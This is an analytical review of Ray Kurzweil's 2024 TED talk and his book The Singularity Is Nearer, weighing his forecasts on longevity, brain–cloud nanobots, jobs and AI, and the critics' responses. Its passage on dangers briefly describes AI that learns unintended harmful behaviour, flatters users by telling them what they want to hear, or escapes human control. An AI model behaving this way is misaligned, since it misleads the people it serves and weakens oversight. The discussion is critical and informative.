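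Supporters of life extension have made much the same point. Ottsjo argues that the study offers no evidence for its title. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* says that past progress is a poor guide because medicine used to treat only the symptoms of ageing, while biotechnology companies are now trying to treat its causes.

That is a fair objection to a forecast for the whole century, and Olshansky and colleagues allow for it. They expect no radical life extension unless researchers find a way to slow biological ageing. But the objection does little to support Kurzweil's date. Fight Aging! acknowledges that none of the new treatments has reached patients on a large scale, and it expects progress over decades. To stop death rates rising with age by 2032, a treatment would probably have to be in large human trials already.

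### From the capillaries to the cloud

Kurzweil's second forecast is that nanobots will link people's brains to the cloud. In an interview summarised by TubeGraph, he said that they will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and wirelessly connect the neocortex to additional digital neurons in the cloud. He said that information from the cloud will then seem like part of a person's own thinking. In the MIT lecture he described the robots as "the size of molecules".

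The robots would have difficulty even getting into the capillaries, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. They would have to be about the size of red blood cells or smaller, and must not block the flow. Once inside, they would still be separated from the neurons by the capillary wall, which in the brain is unusually good at keeping things out. To communicate with neurons, they would have to cross the wall or detect and send signals through it. A robot the size of a blood cell would have very little room for a radio or a power supply, and one the size of a molecule would have none.

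Nobody has built such a robot. Researchers have used folded DNA to carry drugs to tumours in mice and release them on contact with a particular molecule. They have also steered magnetic capsules through the blood vessels of large animals, but the capsules need large magnets outside the body and much wider vessels than such a robot would. Neither device can record a neuron's activity or send data.

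Kurzweil treats today's brain implants as the start of the second step. In October 2024 he said that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had put its device in two paralysed patients, who could control a computer with their thoughts. Neuralink reported 12 patients by September 2025. The operation requires a hole in the skull, through which a robot inserts threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the brain. The neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, or roughly 16 million for every electrode.

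Synchron, a rival that Kurzweil also mentioned, implants its device without opening the skull. Surgeons thread it through a vein in the neck into a large vein at the top of the brain. Ten people received the device in the company's first two trials. This is the closest approach yet to Kurzweil's route through the bloodstream, but the vein is hundreds of times wider than a capillary. Because the device stays inside the vein, its electrodes record the brain's signals from outside its tissue.

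These implants are also slow. Neuralink's first patient reached about 8 bits per second when moving a cursor. In the October 2024 interview, the figure given for ordinary human communication was about 40 bits per second, and Kurzweil wants implants to work at the speed of thought, which is much faster. NAB Amplify quotes him as saying that the technology "needs to be faster than it is today", and he expects that to happen by the 2030s.

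More speed wouldn't be enough, because these implants mostly carry signals out of the brain, while Kurzweil's cloud would have to put ideas in. Cochlear implants send information inward, but they stimulate the hearing nerve, and the brain has to learn to interpret the signals as sound. Nobody knows which neurons would have to fire, and in what pattern, for a fact from a remote computer to feel like a memory. The pattern would probably differ between people.

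The digital neurons in the cloud look easier to provide because the computers already exist, but they can't extend anyone's thinking until the link to the neocortex works. A person with a Neuralink implant can already ask a chatbot a question without touching a keyboard, but still has to read the answer on a screen.

### How the date has moved

Kurzweil's forecasts for the brain have slipped less than his forecasts for medical nanobots. At TED2005, he showed a design for a robotic red blood cell and said that a person with a tenth of their red cells replaced by these robots could sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours. He forecast this and a robotic white blood cell for around 2020, and told the audience it was "not as futuristic as it may sound". In his 2024 book, he forecasts medical nanobots for the 2030s.

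In his 2005 talk, Kurzweil included nanobots in the brain in his picture of 2029, and TED's summary of the talk dates them to the 2020s. He said they would replace the signals from a person's real senses with those of a virtual world and greatly expand human intelligence. At TED2014 he said they would link the brain to the cloud in 20 years, or about 2034. By 2024 he was saying the 2030s, while TubeGraph's summary gives the 2030s and 2040s. Compared with the 2029 date he gave in 2005, the brain forecast has moved back by one to ten years if he means the 2030s, or by twenty if he means the end of the 2040s.

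Kurzweil expected the medical robots to come first. In 2005 he said that a device the size of a blood cell had cured type 1 diabetes in rats. He has diabetes himself, and in 2025 he told NPR that he had overcome it with an artificial pancreas. The device, which he wears outside his body, measures his glucose and calculates how much insulin he needs.

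## How does the talk compare with The Singularity Is Nearer, and how were the two received?

Kurzweil's talk is a short version of the hopeful parts of his book. The book also covers consciousness, jobs and the dangers of AI, which he barely mentioned on stage. Few people wrote about the talk, but many reviewed the book. On the whole, reviewers trusted Kurzweil more on computers than on politics or human nature.

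### The book and its argument

Viking published *The Singularity Is Nearer* on 25 June 2024 as a sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The new book was originally due in 2021, and the delay let Kurzweil cover ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. Even so, he wrote in 2023 that any book about such fast progress would be out of date by the time it was published, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*.

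Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with a more efficient way of organising information. The first begins with atoms, and later ones bring life, brains and technology. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge. In his Nature review of the book, *Silicon Valley is cheerleading the prospect of human–AI hybrids* (2024), the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin reports that Kurzweil expects these hybrids to eventually turn all ordinary matter into "computronium", a hypothetical material that computes with extreme efficiency.

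At TED, Kurzweil compared the brain–cloud connection to a phone. In the book he gives a better reason to want the connection, which is that people would gain new kinds of thought as well as quicker access to facts. He argues that the neocortex consists of small repeating modules of about 100 neurons, which learn to recognise patterns. The modules form a hierarchy, with more abstract ideas at the higher levels. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes his conclusion that a link to the cloud would allow "even more abstract thought" than the brain can manage alone.

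This assumes that the digital layers would work with the biological ones. Sam Kean doubts that in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, using one of Kurzweil's own examples. In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* For a clue about an elected body with 736 members, Watson correctly chose the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Kurzweil concludes that Watson's way of thinking was alien to ours, and Kean asks how a brain could make sense of such a system. Engineers could try to imitate the neocortex more closely, but nobody knows how much of its detail they would have to copy.

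Kurzweil's main predicted dates are the same as in 2005, and The New Republic's reviewer calls the book more of a progress report than a sequel. The new material includes large language models and AlphaFold. Kurzweil also spends less time on his critics, mainly returning to the dispute over consciousness. In 2005 he gave them a long chapter, with ten pages on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer could manipulate symbols without understanding them.

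### What Kurzweil left out at TED

East Carolina University's library catalogue lists eight chapters in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. At TED, Kurzweil drew mostly on the ones about AI, rising living standards and health, and used almost nothing from "Who am I?", "Future of jobs: good or bad?" and "Peril". He said he couldn't explain the book's 50 or so graphs on stage, but would explain them to anyone who talked to him later.

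"Who am I?" bears on what Kurzweil promised at TED, because a longer life and a better mind are of little use to someone who doesn't survive the change. He thinks consciousness is much like a fundamental force of the universe, which complex information processing "awakens". He borrows this idea, panprotopsychism, from the philosopher David Chalmers. On this view, consciousness doesn't depend on a particular material. A picture file looks the same on a floppy disk or a USB drive, and Kurzweil thinks a mind could likewise move from neurons to silicon. He adds that if a machine might plausibly be conscious, the safest moral choice is to assume that it is.

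Kurzweil also thinks of a person as a pattern of information, which a computer could back up. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that after too many enhancements, "the person who remains may not even be you", so people could end their own lives without knowing it. A defender of Kurzweil can reply that everyone changes gradually and remains the same person, but after the millionfold increase in intelligence that Kurzweil predicts, the original pattern might be a tiny part of the whole.

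In the chapter on jobs, Kurzweil cites a 2023 McKinsey report, which found that existing technology could automate 63% of working time in developed economies. According to the Cato review, McKinsey expected half of that change by 2045, while Kurzweil thinks it could happen by 2030. He expects AI to create new kinds of work, and enough wealth to support people who can't retrain. "Our main struggle will be for purpose and meaning," he writes, as quoted in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024).

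People have found new work after earlier waves of automation, which gives his view some support. But AGI as he defines it would also have the skills that new office jobs require.

### The dangers in the book

Nautilus' reviewer counts about 20 pages on dangers in the book. Kurzweil covers nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, nanobots and AI, and he usually proposes building defences with the same technology.

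Kurzweil proposes a defence against viruses that would sequence a new one in about a day and then rapidly design countermeasures. The worst case for nanobots is "grey goo", robots that endlessly copy themselves and consume everything around them. His defence is "blue goo", protective nanobots that would have to be in place worldwide before the harmful ones began to spread.

Kurzweil (2006) had also recommended a "broadcast architecture", in which a robot doesn't carry all the instructions it needs to copy itself. He considered this safer than biology, where a cell does carry them. It would protect against accidents better than against attacks, because an attacker could build robots with the full instructions.

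He divides the risks from AI into three kinds:

- **Misuse:** the AI does what its operators want, and they want to harm others.
- **Outer misalignment:** the instructions people give the AI don't match what they really want.
- **Inner misalignment:** the AI learns ways of reaching its goal that lead to harmful behaviour.

Kurzweil sounds more worried in the book than he did at TED. If people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies, he writes, "our very survival is in question". *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract adapted for TIME (Kurzweil, 2024), goes into more detail. He says people won't fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them. He also expects military powers to race for such an AI, which could lead them to neglect safety.

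Kurzweil supports the Asilomar principles, guidelines from a 2017 conference he attended. One principle is that people should be able to find out why an AI caused harm. He also praises research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to make an AI report everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. And he wants to distribute the power of AI widely, so that it reflects the values of humanity as a whole.

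Kurzweil's most hopeful argument is that markets give developers strong reasons to make AI beneficial, because people build it to solve human problems and each step has to win acceptance from customers. The argument holds for faults that customers can see. But an AI that tells people what they want to hear might sell very well, and Kurzweil says that risk is growing. Customers also have little influence over an arms race between governments.

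In 2005 Kurzweil was gloomier about hostile AI. According to Shortform's *Ray Kurzweil on the Negative Impact of Technology on Society*, he thought there might be no defence against it, because it would be more intelligent than the people it threatened. Bill Hibbard, in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, suggested regulating the values of AIs and building compliant ones to help detect and eliminate those that didn't comply. He noted that Kurzweil already recommended this kind of defence for genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Hibbard's proposal would require powerful AIs that people could trust, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make them.

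Kurzweil's public comments on AI risk vary. In his October 2025 MIT lecture, he said that the threats from AI "are real, must be taken seriously", and that people are "not doomed to fail" at controlling them. At an event about the book, someone asked him about "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Vargas reports in *Society alum, Ray Kurzweil discusses the future of AI* that Kurzweil replied by talking about employment growth, which doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI.

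### Would merging with AI keep people safe?

Kurzweil's most distinctive reply to fears about AI is that people won't have to compete with it. He writes in the book that once AIs are part of us, "it is we who will be doing those things".

Kurzweil's own dates count against this, because they put AGI years before the full merger. In the meantime, machines would match or beat people at every intellectual task while most human brains stayed as they are. He also expects AI to improve extremely fast once it can develop itself without human help, so it could be far ahead of people before the nanobots needed for any merger exist.

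Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders believe AI has begun to drive change faster than humans can keep up with. In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", though he didn't mean a merger. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman wasn't very confident that AI could improve itself without something going wrong for people. He called for limits on how fast AI improves itself and how much smarter than people it becomes. Kurzweil would rather make people smarter so they can keep up, but that only helps if the technology arrives in time.

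A merger also wouldn't determine the AI's goals. MIRI, a research institute that considers AGI lethally dangerous, argues that in principle intelligence can serve any goal. This argument applies to Kurzweil's forecast, though it isn't aimed at him. A person with a million times more computing power would be better at getting what they wanted, whether or not it was good for anyone else. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that these methods "will enhance our intelligence regardless of our values".

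The digital part of a merged mind might also have goals of its own. Kurzweil expects that part to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, making most human thinking nonbiological by the late 2030s. He asks where human decision-making would be then but doesn't answer clearly. If the digital part did most of the thinking, its goals could override the person's. Developers would therefore have to align an AI with human goals before connecting anyone to it, so merging can't replace alignment. Kurzweil partly agrees, since he wants people to focus on making AI safe instead of relying on an "unstable distinction" between humans and AI.

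Kurzweil answers that AI will reflect human values because it grows out of human society. He returned to this idea in Fortune in November 2026, when asked whether people can and should merge with AI. He said that machines that use language "did not come from Mars" and that people created them as "a way of us expanding who we are". He thinks this kind of expansion defines humans.

That is a good reason to see AI as a human achievement, but a poor reason to expect it to be safe. People also created nuclear weapons, which Kurzweil includes among the perils he describes. And if an AI can learn harmful behaviour that its makers didn't intend, as he says it can, its human origin doesn't guarantee that it shares their values.

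Kurzweil now has a professional interest in the merger too. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported in September that he had become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain–computer interface that uses nanoparticles inhaled through the nose and needs no surgery. Kurzweil had predicted a merger for decades before he became an adviser, so the role doesn't explain his view.

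### Responses to the talk

The few responses to the talk are mostly short. A Leiden student who was looking for good news about the future blogged that the talk was "a very hopeful message", but kept feeling that none of it was true. NAB Amplify's article is approving and mixes the talk with Kurzweil's other interviews and essays. The Australian air force's summary, in which it tells military readers that understanding AI's development is crucial, lists five key points, none of which concerns risk.

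In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a magazine article about the talk, Derho writes that Kurzweil called for "robust regulatory frameworks". This is probably wrong, because Kurzweil doesn't mention regulation in the first half of the talk, and it doesn't appear in the air force's summary of the whole talk. Derho also says Kurzweil discussed the rise of machine learning in the 1980s and the importance of big data, but Kurzweil went straight from the 1950s and 1960s to thumbs, tools and his chart. The remark about regulation fits the book better, since Kurzweil welcomes the European Union's AI Act there.

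Two critics complained about the optimism of AI talks at TED2024. Neither mentioned Kurzweil, though he too spent little time on the risks. Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) said that big names in technology had mentioned the risks only briefly. It discussed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the investor Vinod Khosla. The AI researcher Gary Marcus criticised Suleyman for barely acknowledging the harms of AI, and argued that people can only reach a good future with AI if they face its limits honestly.

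TED featured Kurzweil again in July 2025, when the TED Radio Hour, which it makes with the American broadcaster NPR, opened an episode called "Prophets of Technology" with him. NPR's page for the segment, *It's only a matter of time before your mind merges with AI* (2025), describes him as famous for accurate predictions. It links to his 2014 talk but not to the one from 2024.

### Reviews of the book

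Penguin Random House, the publisher, has collected the most favourable comments in *Praise for The Singularity is Nearer*. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and said Kurzweil's "capacity for predictive thinking should not be underestimated". The Boston Globe said nobody is more optimistic about technology than Kurzweil, which is less clearly a compliment.

Some of his critics also respect his record on computing. The New Republic's reviewer says that many of his long-range claims about computing power have been accurate. Honigmann (2024) says in the Spectator article *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* that Kurzweil seemed wildly over-optimistic twenty years ago but now looks conservative beside much of Silicon Valley. Kurzweil's books inspired DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Anthropic researcher Jan Leike to devote their careers to AI, according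 to TIME's September 2024 profile, *Ray Kurzweil*.

Reviewers with very different politics agree that Kurzweil pays too little attention to power. Honigmann, writing in a conservative magazine, calls him "a master of all sciences except politics". Honigmann expects that every technology in the book will at first create losers faster than it improves society, and says governments haven't become exponentially better at handling such problems. The reviewer for the left-leaning New Republic considers the chapters on social and economic disruption the weakest, and mentions a Meta project that could predict with 97% accuracy which words its users were thinking. Kurzweil was disappointed that Meta had stopped it.

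Cato's reviewer shares Kurzweil's preference for letting inventors work without asking permission, but worries that it may be naive, because governments could use AI to watch and censor their citizens. This is a serious weakness in the forecast. Whoever ran the cloud could have access to people's thoughts, so it matters who that would be and what rules they would follow.

Kean also objects that the physical world changes more slowly than computers do. "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes," he writes, since crops need time to grow however quickly farmers exchange information, and drugs still need testing in living bodies. Nautilus' reviewer similarly says the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends. Both points are stronger against the forecasts about nanobots and ageing than against the one about AGI, which depends far less on slow physical processes.

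Gomez-Marin's review in Nature is among the harshest. He accuses Kurzweil of confusing computation with intelligence and consciousness, and calls his vision a pseudo-religion. But he says little to show that a computer couldn't be conscious, and a forecast can resemble a religion and still come true. He also says Kurzweil wants people to embrace technology first and agree on rules later. That is a little unfair, because Kurzweil welcomes some early regulation, though he relies heavily on governments to learn quickly from their mistakes. In the scholarly review essay *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) finds the book thought-provoking but says it neglects the ethical and social problems of such large changes.

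The writer Nathaniel Rich reviewed the book for The New York Times, and Picciano reproduces the review in *New Book*. Rich quotes Kurzweil's assurance that "society will adapt" and says that optimism taken this far becomes fatalism. He also objects to Kurzweil's low opinion of human bodies and brains, and to his idea that readers could settle how beautiful a poem is by scoring it from 0 to 100. Rich finds the clearest expression of Kurzweil's ambition in the book's conversation with a chatbot trained on the writings of Kurzweil's father, a composer who died in 1970. Kurzweil calls the chatbot "the first step in bringing my father back".
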